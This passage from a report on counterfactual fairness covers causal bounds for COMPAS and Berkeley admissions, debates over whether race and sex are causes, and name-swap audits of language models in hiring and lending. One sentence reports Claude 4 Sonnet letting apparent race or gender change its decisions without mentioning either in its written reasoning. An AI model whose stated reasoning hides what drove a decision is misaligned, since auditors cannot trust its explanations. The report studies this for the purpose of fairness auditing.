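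This is feasible because a hidden variable needs only a limited number of values. If it affects a cluster of four yes-or-no variables with no other causes, 2⁴ + 1 = 17 values are enough to reproduce any data on them together with the effect in question. The method therefore assumes nothing about the form of the equations, but the recorded variables must be discrete. On simulated data with 50,000 records, the ranges contained the true effects.

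For COMPAS, the paper reduces each variable to two values. It compares African-American defendants with all others, people over 30 with people under 30, and men with women, and counts a score above 5 as high. It allows race, age and sex to share hidden causes with other variables, but allows no direct effects among the three. It also forbids arrows into them from the number of prior offences or the charge degree, because race, age and sex come first in time. It therefore drops the assumption that A has no hidden common causes but keeps the assumption that A has no recorded cause.

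The results, in percentage points, are:

| Attribute | Observed gap in high scores | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 25.4 | 0 | 0 | 23.5 to 27.7 |
| Age | −20.2 | 3.3 to 45.1 | −11.1 to −3.5 | −26.1 to 31.6 |
| Sex | 6.3 | 0 | −2.0 to 16.6 | −12.8 to 15.2 |

The direct effect in this table is for the opposite change, such as from over 30 to under 30, so one has to subtract it when calculating the gap.

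The range for race is narrow only because the graph contains no path of arrows from race to the score. The direct and indirect effects must therefore be zero, and the spurious effect must equal the whole gap. The remaining width is mostly sampling error. The missing path also implies that COMPAS is counterfactually fair with respect to race. These results depend on the graph having no arrow from race to prior offences, but the paper's introductory example includes that arrow because judges may treat the same act more strictly when the defendant belongs to a particular race.

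The paper also misdescribes this result. It says that if someone who isn't African-American had been African-American, their chance of a high score would have been 23 to 27 points higher through spurious paths. But in the paper's graph, changing that person's race would not change their score. The 23 to 27 points are a difference between two groups of people who also differ in other ways. The paper is more convincing when it argues that such a gap can still be unfair. If the hidden cause is where people live, a scoring algorithm could infer someone's neighbourhood and use it against African-American defendants.

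For sex, the ranges for both the indirect and the spurious effect include zero. For age, the ranges for the direct and spurious effects are even wider, and the figures are hard to reconcile. The paper's text puts the direct effect of going from under 30 to over 30 between −23.5 and 0.1 points and concludes that being older lowers the score. But another estimate, which it describes as the same effect without conditioning on age, runs from −0.4 to 9.8. A larger dataset would not narrow these ranges much, because most of the uncertainty comes from the hidden causes, not the sample size. The 95% range also depends on how the algorithm draws its random models, so an auditor who wants a guarantee would have to use the lowest and highest possible values, which are further apart.

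### Berkeley with and without hidden causes

The Berkeley admissions data show how much a conclusion about discrimination can depend on which hidden causes the analyst allows. In the original 1975 study, Bickel and others found no significant difference between men's and women's admission rates within departments and concluded that the admissions committees showed no pattern of discrimination. In an exchange published in 1977, the statistician William Kruskal objected that an applicant's state of residence might affect both the choice of department and the admission decision.

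Bhadane and colleagues calculate what the data can still show if such a factor exists. For any one department, the direct effect of being a woman on the chance of admission is at least

$$P(\text{applies there, admitted} \mid \text{woman}) + P(\text{applies there, rejected} \mid \text{man}) - 1$$

and at most

$$1 - P(\text{applies there, rejected} \mid \text{woman}) - P(\text{applies there, admitted} \mid \text{man}).$$

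Subtracting the first from the second gives the width of this range, which is 2 minus the sum of the share of women who apply to the department and the share of men who do. The width doesn't depend on whom the department admits. If a tenth of each sex applies, the width is 1.8 out of a possible 2. In all six departments in the dataset, the range extends below −0.6 and above +0.6, so the data are consistent with being a woman lowering an applicant's chance of admission by 60 percentage points or raising it by 60. The constraint that these data satisfied earlier in the report only requires the range to include zero.

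In a second dataset, of 5,239 PhD students at a large Dutch university between 2011 and 2021, 6.57% of the men and 3.68% of the women graduated cum laude. Unlike at Berkeley, the gap persists within academic fields. This is evidence of unfairness if there are no hidden causes, but Bhadane and colleagues find that the data are inconclusive if a hidden factor can affect both the choice of field and the award.

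All of this assumes that sex itself has no hidden causes. The last column of the table drops that assumption too:

| Question | No hidden causes | Hidden cause of department or field and of the decision | Hidden cause of sex as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did sex affect admission to Berkeley by any route? | yes | yes | undecidable |
| Did sex directly affect admission within Berkeley's departments? | no evidence that it did | undecidable | undecidable |
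| Did sex directly affect the PhD awards? | yes | undecidable | undecidable |

The first row stays the same in the second column because Bhadane and colleagues prove that counterfactual fairness still implies demographic parity in that setting, and the overall admission rates violate parity. The proof requires sex to be unconfounded. If sex is confounded, the 9.6-point gap could be spurious.

Few people would suggest that sex has a hidden cause in the general population, but selection into the applicant pool can create the same dependence as such a cause would. In that case, even data that violated the constraint would not prove that a department had discriminated.

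## Whether race and sex can be treated as causes

Every method so far requires working out what a person's record would have been if their race or sex had been different. Anthis and Veitch show how unclear this can be with the example of Bob, a hypothetical Black defendant. A judge or an algorithm decides that he is at high risk of reoffending, based on where he has lived, the jobs he has held, and his arrests and convictions. If Bob were white, would his parents and grandparents be white too? Would white parents have raised him in the same majority-Black neighbourhood? Anthis and Veitch say that the fairness literature has no established answers, and they don't try to provide any.

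The answer can determine whether a model is fair. Suppose a risk score is a person's number of arrests, plus 3 points if they grew up in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Bob has four arrests and grew up in such a neighbourhood, so he scores 7. Here are three ways he could have been white:

| What is different | Arrests | Neighbourhood points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The court's file lists him as white | 4 | 3 | 7 |
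| The police have always taken him for white | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| He was born to white parents who lived elsewhere | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The notation A ← a′ is the same for all three changes, but the score is counterfactually fair to Bob only if we mean the first.

### No causation without manipulation

In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland argued that something can be a cause only if it could in principle be a treatment in an experiment. His slogan was "no causation without manipulation". An experimenter can give a patient a drug or withhold it, but can't assign anyone a race. Holland later wrote that, as a white person, he found it close to ridiculous to ask what would have happened to him if he had been Black.

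Marcellesi (2013), in *Is race a cause?*, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. Race is a necessary property of a person, so nobody could have been of a different race.
2. A statement that begins "if this person had been of another race" therefore can't be true in any informative way.
3. The effect of race on a person is the difference between their outcomes under two races, so this effect is undefined.
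4. Every cause has a defined effect of this kind.
5. Race is therefore not a cause.

If this is right, counterfactual fairness with respect to race has no meaning, because there is no such thing as the prediction a person would have received with another race. Demographic parity would be unaffected, since it only compares actual groups.

Marcellesi rejects the first and fourth steps. A child's performance in primary school clearly affects which secondary school the child attends, though Holland thought that it couldn't be a treatment either. So some causes don't have the kind of defined effect that step 4 demands. Holland supports step 1 only by arguing that no experiment could assign race. But an event could have turned out differently even if no experimenter could have arranged it, just as a volcano that erupted might not have erupted.

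Marcellesi also doubts that the experiment is impossible. If a person's race depends on biological and environmental factors, researchers could assign both at random thirty days after conception, using genetic engineering and moving embryos between mothers. This would be unethical and far beyond present technology, but it wouldn't break any law of nature.

The volcano reply is convincing, but the embryo experiment works only for some concepts of race. Marcellesi concedes that the experiment wouldn't assign race if a person's race depends on who their biological parents are, and ancestry is a large part of how Americans classify one another. The experiment also changes a child's home and neighbourhood along with their genes. It would therefore give Bob a well-defined counterfactual, but nearly everything about his life would be different, as in the last row of the table.

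A related objection is that no aspect of race can be a cause, because race has many aspects and it isn't obvious that any intervention could control them all. Silva dismisses this in a footnote as an old zombie. He quotes a remark that many of the statisticians who deny that race and sex are causes have worked for the Educational Testing Service, which has an interest in denying that either affects SAT scores. The remark about motives isn't an argument, but Silva is right that the objection's conclusion doesn't follow, because we may be able to change one aspect of race even if we can't change all of them. That isn't enough for counterfactual fairness, though, since an analyst still has to decide which aspects A includes.

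### Changing one part of race

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, argue that researchers should divide race into elements and study each one separately. They recommend two research designs. One measures how people respond to a racial cue, such as a photograph. The other compares members of the same racial group who differ in some element that could be changed. For example, a researcher could compare Black families who won a housing lottery and moved to another neighbourhood with Black families who lost and stayed.

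In *When Your Epistemology Won't Cooperate with Reality*, Pepinsky (2014) endorses this approach but suspects that it manipulates only the conditions in which people encounter and understand race, not race itself. That seems right, though it often doesn't matter. A city that wants to know whether moving families helps them doesn't need to know the effect of race as a whole. But a counterfactually fair risk score for Bob requires a single change from Black to white, and separate estimates of the effects of neighbourhood and skin colour don't show how to combine those effects into one.

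Tolbert (2024), in *Causal Agnosticism About Race*, compares this problem to one in cholesterol research. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which lowers it. The effect of raising someone's total by 20 points therefore depends on how many of those points are LDL. If race is a cluster of variables, changing someone's race is ambiguous in the same way.

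One can also avoid changing race at all. VanderWeele and Robinson (2014), in *Rejoinder*, say that a regression that includes race can have a causal interpretation without any imagined intervention on race. The intervention can be on something else, such as socioeconomic status. Suppose a disease has these rates:

| Group | Rate among poor people | Rate among others | Share who are poor | Overall rate |
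|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20% | 10% | 80% | 18% |
| White | 15% | 5% | 40% | 9% |

If poverty causes the difference between the two columns of rates, reducing the share of Black people who are poor to 40% would lower their overall rate to 14% and shrink the gap between the groups from 9 percentage points to 5. VanderWeele and Robinson add that the interpretation depends on whether the analyst adjusts for socioeconomic status from early or late in life. For example, discrimination at work may already have lowered an adult's income, so the gap that remains after equalising adult incomes leaves out the effect of that discrimination.

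This calculation requires assumptions about what causes poverty, but none about what causes race. It is useful for deciding how to reduce a disparity, but it doesn't answer the question about Bob, because it describes what would happen to a group if its circumstances changed, not what Bob's score would have been if he were white.

### Changing what the decision-maker perceives

In *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, Greiner and Rubin (2011) propose studying the effects of perceived race or sex instead of the trait itself. They discuss studies of race in death penalty cases. Nobody can change a defendant's race, but we can imagine a prosecutor reading the same file and believing that the defendant is white. Studying perception also makes the timing clear, because nothing that happened before the prosecutor formed that belief can be an effect of it.

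According to *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021), Kusner and colleagues defend treating race as a cause by arguing that researchers can run experiments on aspects of it, such as perceived race. But this defence supports a much narrower counterfactual than the one in their law school models, which also recompute the applicant's GPA and LSAT score. To justify recomputing these, an experiment would have to change how teachers and everyone else had perceived the applicant throughout their life.

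Marcellesi thinks that perceptions can't replace race in explanations of discrimination. Imagine a society with two racial groups and one employer, who pays members of group A 30% less than equally qualified members of group B because the employer believes their work is worth less. It seems natural to say that a worker from group A would have earned more as a member of group B. Someone who denies that race is a cause has to say that the employer's perception caused the gap. Marcellesi objects that:

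- employers also respond to their perceptions of experience and education, and nobody concludes that experience and education aren't causes
- when there are many employers, it is unclear whose perceptions matter
- if skin colour causes the perception and race doesn't, then this is discrimination by skin colour, not race.

The last objection seems too strict. An employer who rejects an applicant for being Black is discriminating by race even if they inferred it from skin colour, and arguably even if they were mistaken about the applicant's race. The objection about many employers is more serious for counterfactual fairness, because a GPA may reflect the perceptions of dozens of people over many years.

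### The argument that sex is partly made of its effects

Pearl and others hold that a trait can be a cause even if nobody could change it in practice. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) raise a different objection to treating sex as a cause, which would apply even if we could change someone's sex. They argue that many of the things causal graphs show as effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social category. Being in summer is part of how we define August in the northern hemisphere, so August doesn't cause summer there. Similarly, they argue that belief in papal infallibility is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, not an effect of it.

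Their argument about sex goes as follows:

1. Each arrow in a causal graph stands for a separate mechanism, and it must be possible to change one mechanism without changing the others. Researchers call this modularity.
2. Suppose a graph of the Berkeley admissions has one arrow from sex to department and another from sex to the admission decision. By modularity, if women and men began to apply to mathematics equally often, sex would mean the same as before and would affect decisions in the same way.
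3. But part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society is that people associate mathematics with men and that more men apply to study it.
4. If that pattern changed, the category of sex would change too, and we would have no reason to expect its other effects to stay the same.
5. The graph therefore misrepresents sex, and separating its direct effect on admissions from its indirect effects is a mistake.

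To support the third step, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but it doesn't seem wrong in the way that sex discrimination is. It would start to seem wrong in that way if society also steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and treated them as a lesser type of person. They conclude that these social patterns are what make it possible to discriminate against a group, so an analyst can't separate the group from the patterns.

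The earlobe example helps explain why sex discrimination is especially objectionable, but it doesn't show that sex isn't a cause. The equations that accompany a causal graph can represent the social patterns. Being born a girl lowers a person's chance of applying in a society that steers girls away from mathematics, and would have a different effect in another society. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would answer that the bare trait isn't what we care about when we object to discrimination. That may be true, but it is a reason to study the trait's effects, as counterfactual fairness does.

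The fourth step is also less convincing when applied to one person than to a whole society. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that an individual Catholic can stop going to Mass without changing what Catholicism is. In the same way, if one law school applicant had been born a man, society would still associate mathematics with men. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that causal graphs are meant to describe general relationships, and that individuals matter only as evidence about those relationships.

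Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument creates a problem for path-dependent versions of counterfactual fairness, which let a model use an applicant's choice of department but not their sex. If the choice of department is part of what sex means, the two may not be clearly separable. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann suggest drawing diagrams of what makes up a social category, so that people can debate which ways of acting on it are wrong. But they don't give a procedure for checking whether a particular prediction is fair.

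In a related argument, Kasirzadeh and Smart distinguish three views of race: that races are biological groups, that races don't exist, and that social and political forces created them. They argue that perhaps only the first is compatible with switching someone's race in a causal model, and they reject that view as scientifically outdated. This argument is too hasty, because Sen and Wasow also regard race as a social construction and still describe parts of it that researchers can change. Kasirzadeh and Smart also misdescribe counterfactual fairness as holding all of a person's other features constant.

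Their practical advice is more useful. They list ten kinds of question for designers to answer before using counterfactuals, including what the designers take race to be, whom they consulted about it and what they lose by turning it into a variable. They also ask how a designer knows which features don't depend on race, and anyone using a method that relies on non-descendants needs to answer that.

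Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's later paper, *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (2024), is about perceived race. Suppose a study compares how prosecutors treat Black and white defendants who have the same criminal record and income. The researchers might assume that perceiving someone as Black doesn't involve any beliefs about their record or income. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann find this implausible, because experiments show that names associated with Black people prompt such beliefs. If the researchers instead accept that perceiving race involves these beliefs but exclude their effects, they are no longer measuring the whole effect of perceived race, and they have decided for themselves which parts of it count as discrimination.

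Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers who test for discrimination to state and defend their assumptions about what race is and what treatment would be fair given what race is. They don't conclude that researchers should stop testing. Their demand is reasonable and applies equally to anyone who draws a causal graph for counterfactual fairness.

### Why birth sex is the easier case

Whether A can have no ancestors depends on what the analyst imagines changing:

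| What changes | Does anything recorded cause it? | Does it share hidden causes with other features? |
|---|---|---|
| A racial cue that a researcher assigns at random | no | no |
| Race as officials ordinarily perceive it | often, such as a name or an address | probably |
| One element of race, such as neighbourhood | often, such as family income | probably |
| Sex at birth | no | hardly, in a whole population |
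| Race at birth | parents' race, if recorded | yes, such as the family's history |

On Holland's view, none of these rows describes an effect of race or sex itself. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection concerns the arrows that leave A, so to them a graph can be wrong even if nothing causes A.

The assumption that a sensitive attribute has no ancestors in the causal graph is easier to defend for birth sex than for race. Boys and girls are born into similar families, whereas race at birth, as Fawkes and colleagues point out, is correlated with family background. Tolbert cites research by the economists Hamilton and Darity, who trace the US racial wealth gap partly to the broken promise of land for people freed from slavery and to later seizures of Black-owned property. They found that inheritances and gifts within families contribute more to the gap than education and income do.

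For example, suppose a child's test score is 5 times their family's wealth, plus noise that averages 0, and discrimination at school takes 4 points off every Black child's score. If wealth averages 2 for Black families and 6 for white families, Black children average 6 points and white children average 30. If a Black child had been white in the same family, they would have scored 4 points more. But a standard model, in which nothing causes race and the noise is independent of it, implies that Black children would have averaged 24 points more if they had been white. Recording the family's wealth doesn't help, because if the model includes no cause of race and no hidden common cause of race and wealth, wealth can only be correlated with the child's race by being an effect of it.

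Fawkes and colleagues relate this difficulty to the dispute about what race is. If race is a biological trait, then the child's race didn't cause the family's wealth, the right answer is 4 and ignorability fails. If race is a social position that is inseparable from unequal resources, then perhaps the child should also get a white family's wealth in the counterfactual world, and 24 could be right. But they doubt that such a counterfactual has a clear meaning, or that a causal framework still makes sense. On this second view, data could also no longer support or contradict ignorability, because it holds only by the analyst's choice to count the family's circumstances as part of the child's race.

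Tolbert concludes that it is reasonable to withhold judgement about whether race causes anything, because any claim about its effects has too many unmeasured confounders for us to accept it. Tolbert also points to a lack of overlap. To separate the effects of race and wealth, a researcher needs to observe Black and white people at the same levels of wealth, and slavery and segregation have left few such comparisons in some places. This conclusion is about the evidence, so race could still be a cause.

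The claim is too broad for experiments in which researchers assign a racial cue at random, because nothing confounds the cue. Tolbert also acknowledges that affluent Black neighbourhoods and poor white ones exist, which makes some comparisons possible. But the claim is a fair warning about the law school and COMPAS data, where nobody assigned anything at random.

### The but-for test in discrimination law

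US courts also use counterfactuals to decide whether an employer has discriminated. Anthis and Veitch mention the but-for test in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), under which a court considers whether the employer would have decided differently if the employee's sex had been different. In that case, the Supreme Court held that firing someone for being gay or transgender is sex discrimination. If an employer fires a man because he is attracted to men but keeps a woman who is attracted to men, the man would have kept his job if he had been a woman.

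Like counterfactual fairness, this test compares a person with a version of themselves with a different sensitive attribute. But the Court kept the employee's attraction to men fixed, whereas Kusner and colleagues would recompute anything that sex affects. That could include whom a person is attracted to, since most women are attracted to men and most men are not.

The result also depends on which description of the man we hold fixed. If he is "attracted to the same sex" in both worlds, as a woman he would have been attracted to women, and the employer might still have fired him. The Court rejected this comparison because an employer can't apply that description without taking the employee's sex into account. This reasoning is closer to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's point about what makes up a category than to anything in a causal graph.

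Another difference is that the but-for test concerns a single decision, so it doesn't cover earlier effects of sex, such as those on an applicant's GPA or LSAT score.

The law can also be stricter than counterfactual fairness. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) point out that Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination, prohibits employers from letting sex be "a motivating factor" in a decision, even if other factors also motivated it. Suppose an employer rejects a woman both because of her sex and because she lacks a required licence. If sex doesn't affect who has a licence, the employer would also have rejected her had she been a man, so the decision passes the but-for test and is counterfactually fair. The decision is still unlawful under the motivating-factor rule.

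## Testing language models by changing names and group terms

Anyone with access to a language model can test whether it treats a woman's CV like a man's by changing only the name and comparing the two answers. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, turned this kind of swap into a measure called *counterfactual token fairness*, where a token is a word or part of a word. It measures how much a classifier's output changes when one group term replaces another. In their example, classifiers for toxic comments labelled "Some people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight" non-toxic.

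Testing a model by changing names or group terms requires no causal graph and no estimates of individual noise terms. The researcher chooses the name or term, so nothing about the applicant causes it, and the no-ancestor assumption holds by design. But the swap changes only the wording of the model's input, whereas counterfactual fairness also requires recomputing everything that the sensitive attribute affected earlier.

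### One CV, two counterfactuals

Anna Reed is a software engineer with six years' experience. Suppose employers in her field were slow to hire women when she graduated, and as a man she would have found work two years sooner. Three scoring rules would treat her as follows:

| Scoring rule | Her CV: Anna, 6 years | Name swapped: Adam, 6 years | Full counterfactual: Adam, 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
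| 10 points per year | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| 10 points per year, plus 5 for a man's name | 60 | 65 | 85 |
| 10 points per year, plus 20 for a woman's name | 80 | 60 | 80 |

The rule that counts only years of experience passes the name-swap test, but it isn't counterfactually fair, because Anna still scores 20 points lower than she would have if employers hadn't been slow to hire her. The rule that adds 20 points for a woman's name is counterfactually fair to her but fails the name-swap test. An auditor can run the name swap on any CV, but can't tell from Anna's CV that she lost two years of experience to slow hiring.

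In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) tried to measure both kinds of effect. They generated 60,884 résumés for five occupations from US population statistics, so that education and experience vary with gender, race and age roughly as they do among real workers. Putting random names on existing résumés would break these links. Language models then scored each résumé from 0 to 100 for a job. Yu and colleagues used Plečko and Bareinboim's template to separate the effects of gender or race that run through education and experience from those that run through name and address.

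The study covered 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and attribute. In 53 of them, the attribute affected scores both through qualifications and through name and address. In six, a direct and an indirect effect cancelled out, so the total effect was about zero.

Yu and colleagues also report a direct effect in 49 of the 80 combinations where the résumé didn't state the attribute, and explain that the models inferred it from entries such as the name. This is puzzling, because an effect that depends on reading the name should count as an effect through the name. They merged rare categories of some variables before estimating the effects, which may have caused part of the name's influence to be counted as direct.

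### Training a text model to ignore a signal

Swapping words is harder when the thing to be changed is spread across the whole text, such as its tone. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, looked for a way to train a model without any swapped examples. Let A be whatever should not influence the prediction, and X(a) the text that would have existed if A had been a. They want a model f to be counterfactually invariant, which here means that

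$$f(X(a)) = f(X(a'))$$

for all values a and a′. Nobody observes both texts, so they derived patterns that an invariant model's predictions must show in ordinary data. The pattern depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text:

| How the data arose | What an invariant model must satisfy |
|---|---|
| The label causes the text (*anti-causal*) | equalized odds |
| The text causes the label (*causal*), and A and the label may share a cause | demographic parity |
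| The text causes the label, and A and the label both affect which texts are in the data | equalized odds |

The last row also requires that the association between A and the label is purely spurious, as in Anthis and Veitch's later theorem, and that A and the label share no hidden cause. The row above it requires that there is no selection.

Predicting a film's star rating from its review is anti-causal, since the reviewer's rating determines what they write. Suppose 80% of the comedies in a dataset have good ratings and only 20% of the horror films do. A model that reads only the reviewer's verdict, and always gets the rating right, predicts "good" for 80% of the comedies and 20% of the horror films. It violates demographic parity even though it ignores genre. Among films with the same rating, its predictions are the same for both genres.

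Predicting whether shoppers will vote a product review helpful is causal, because they vote after reading it. Suppose book buyers write only positive reviews and vote every review helpful, while clothes buyers write only negative reviews and vote a review helpful only if it is clear. The type of product is a shared cause of a review's sentiment and its votes. If half the reviews of each type are clear, a model that predicts from clarity alone satisfies demographic parity between positive and negative reviews. But among the reviews voted helpful, half of the positive ones and all of the negative ones are clear, so the model violates equalized odds. Requiring equalized odds would therefore rule out predicting from clarity alone, even though that already ignores sentiment.

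Veitch and colleagues train a model by adding a penalty to the usual prediction error. The penalty measures the distance between the distributions of predictions for different values of A, either over all the texts (for parity) or separately for the texts with each label (for equalized odds).

They tested this with BERT, a language model they fine-tuned on each task. In one experiment they marked common words in Amazon clothing reviews, changing "the" to "thexxxxx", for example, so that the marks correlated with the review's score. They then switched the marks and counted how often the predicted score changed. These data are anti-causal, and only 1.4% of predictions changed with the equalized odds penalty, compared with 2.8% at best with the parity penalty.

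In more natural data, they swapped positive and negative adjectives. The penalty that matched the causal structure made models less sensitive to the swap, but in the anti-causal data the parity penalty made them more sensitive. The matching penalty also helped when the association between sentiment and label changed after training. In the helpfulness task, the model trained without a penalty did worse than chance when the association reversed strongly enough. The penalised models did better under this change but lost some accuracy on data like the training set.

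These experiments, unlike Anthis and Veitch's on income data, tested whether training a model to satisfy a group measure stops its individual predictions from changing. The results are encouraging, although independence doesn't guarantee invariance. A mark on the word "the" is also easy to separate from the rest of a review, which may not be true of the effects of race or sex on a CV.

The method also assumes that the part of the text that A doesn't affect is statistically independent of A. If a writer's region influences both their dialect and the topics they write about, a model trained to ignore dialect will also lose useful information about the topic.

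### What name swaps have found

Most recent studies of large language models only test them. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to give applicants a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of made-up profiles for real job postings. The profiles in a pair differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or distinctively white. These are five of the results:

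| Model | Released | Callback rate for white names minus rate for Black names | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 points | yes |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | yes |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 | no |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 | no |

The field experiment that Gao and colleagues copied found a gap of 1.6 points in favour of white names at large American companies. No model released since 2024 significantly favoured white names. Most of the newer models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points, whereas GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.9. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in how developers train models to behave explain the reversal. That is plausible, but the study includes only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5, to represent the older generation.

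Names also change answers more often than the net gap suggests. Llama-3.1-8B gave the two names different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. The difference favoured the Black name in about 2,180 of these pairs and the white name in about 1,460, a net gap of 3 points. Even the most consistent of the newer models gave different answers in 547 pairs, or 2.3%. However, some of these differences may have nothing to do with race, since replacing one white name with another might also change the answer.

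*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) included swaps within the same group as a control. The study sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients. The models rated people from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked people in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. Black names got ratings about 0.05 points higher, and the gap in shortlisting was 0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval that included zero. Being listed first moved a candidate up by 0.11 places, which was at least as large as any demographic effect on the rankings, though the difference could be due to chance.

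Vohra and Ravikiran also found that having models rank identical applications is useless as a test for bias. The models always ranked the four candidates as equal, whether they differed in race or only in a hobby. When asked what the request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on groups of candidates whose applications also differed in quality. To check that their method could detect bias, they planted disparities in the triage rankings, and they reliably recovered the larger ones but not the smallest. Their study is good evidence against large gaps in these models under short, simple prompts, but it used only 12 basic profiles in each field.

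In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models, most of them older, to estimate salaries from résumés and found a consistent gap in the other direction. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. They tested each model in two roles, an ordinary recruiter and a senior expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions got a higher average salary estimate, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

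But the two versions differed in more than the name, because male versions used words such as "decisive" and female versions used words such as "empathetic". Using 300 résumés and four of the models, Keita and colleagues separated the effect of this wording from that of the name, title and pronouns. The male-coded wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. The male name, title and pronouns alone raised it in three of the four models for the ordinary recruiter, and in one for the senior expert. Only this second effect is a response to plainly stated gender, and where it was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap.

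A model may also influence a decision without making it. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examined nearly one million summaries that language models wrote of 1,073 résumés, with the names on the résumés varied. Changing the name mainly affected how the candidate was evaluated in the summary, not which facts were reported.

*Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) reports much larger gaps in lending. Four small open models made 267,936 evaluations of mortgage applications based on real ones. Three of them denied applications from minority neighbourhoods significantly more often than financially identical ones from white neighbourhoods, by up to 20.6 percentage points. The study changed the neighbourhood's racial make-up, not the applicant's name, so it measures how the models respond to a place and isn't comparable with a 2-point gap between names. A lender that refuses loans in minority neighbourhoods may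 still be discriminating by race.

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an earlier audit that used 42 prompt templates. In that audit, models gave less favourable advice for names associated with women and racial minorities, and the least favourable for names associated with Black women.

### What else changes with a name

A first name suggests more than race or gender. Keita and colleagues cite research showing that names also suggest a person's education, income and citizenship. Fashions in names change, so Yu and colleagues considered the applicant's age when they chose first names. If a model prefers Emily to Lakisha, it may be responding partly to social class. Researchers can reduce this problem by using many names for each group and matching them on perceived class, but they can't easily find names that signal only race.

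The opposite problem is that a model may not detect the signal. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group in 504 résumés that contained both a name and other clues. The models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time, but the Native American versions only 48% of the time and the white versions 8%, mostly because they answered that the group was unclear. If a model can't identify an applicant's group, equal treatment is weak evidence of how it would treat someone whose group was clear.

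Changing one word can also produce a text that nobody would write. If a CV mentions the women's rowing team or a degree from Morehouse, a college for men, changing only the applicant's name creates a contradiction, and the model may be responding to that. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) notes that researchers had mostly tested token swaps on short texts or texts with a single sensitive word, and proposes changing several such words together. This makes the text more coherent, but somebody has to decide which words count as signals of the sensitive attribute. Changing the rowing team seems harmless, but changing the college also gives the applicant a different education, which brings the test closer to the full counterfactual.

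Some differences in the answers are appropriate. A man and a woman who ask which cancer screenings they need should get different lists. A sentence that uses "gay" as an insult is toxic, while the same sentence with "straight" is hardly an insult. A test that requires identical outputs would count both differences as failures.

OpenAI avoids this in its own test by counting only harmful stereotypes. According to its system card for GPT-5.6 (2026), a simulated user gives a name more common among men or women, such as Brian or Ashley, and then asks for something, such as a fairytale. Another model, GPT-4o, rates the differences between the replies, and OpenAI says its ratings agree with people's. The test has over 600 prompts, which OpenAI chose because they often produced biased replies from the older GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI considers them about ten times harder than ordinary use, so it divides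 the score by ten to estimate typical bias. That adjustment may not suit a newer model, and prompts chosen for GPT-4o-mini's biased replies could miss biases that only appeared later.

### Trying to remove the effect

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tried four such instructions on real information technology résumés. In simple prompts, the gaps between groups were close to zero. When they added details that a real employer might include, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates. For Mistral Small, the gap between Black and white candidates rose from 2 points to 11.

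These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be less fragile. Still, the result is a reason not to rely too heavily on Vohra and Ravikiran's finding of no bias, since their prompts were also minimal. Fairness instructions weren't dependable in Keita and colleagues' study either, where assigning models the role of a senior expert with fairness training narrowed the salary gap in some and widened it in others.

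Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender. Neither appeared in the model's written reasoning, so an auditor could discover the effect only by changing the apparent race or gender and comparing the decisions.

Developers can also change the training. Garg and colleagues tested three methods:

- *Blindness* hides the group terms from the classifier.
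- *Counterfactual augmentation* adds copies of the training texts with the terms swapped.
- *Counterfactual logit pairing* penalises the difference between the classifier's scores for a text and its swapped copy.

Blindness and logit pairing reduced the classifier's sensitivity to group terms without harming its performance. But hiding names and group terms in a long document may not conceal a person's demographic identity. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites research in which nine open models could infer demographic identity from the prose of résumés after obvious identifiers were removed.

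Karvonen and Marks had more success by editing a model's internal activations, the lists of numbers that it computes while reading a text. Their method has three steps:

1. Run the model on texts that differ in race or gender, and average the activations for each group. The difference between the averages, after rescaling, gives a direction u that represents the attribute.
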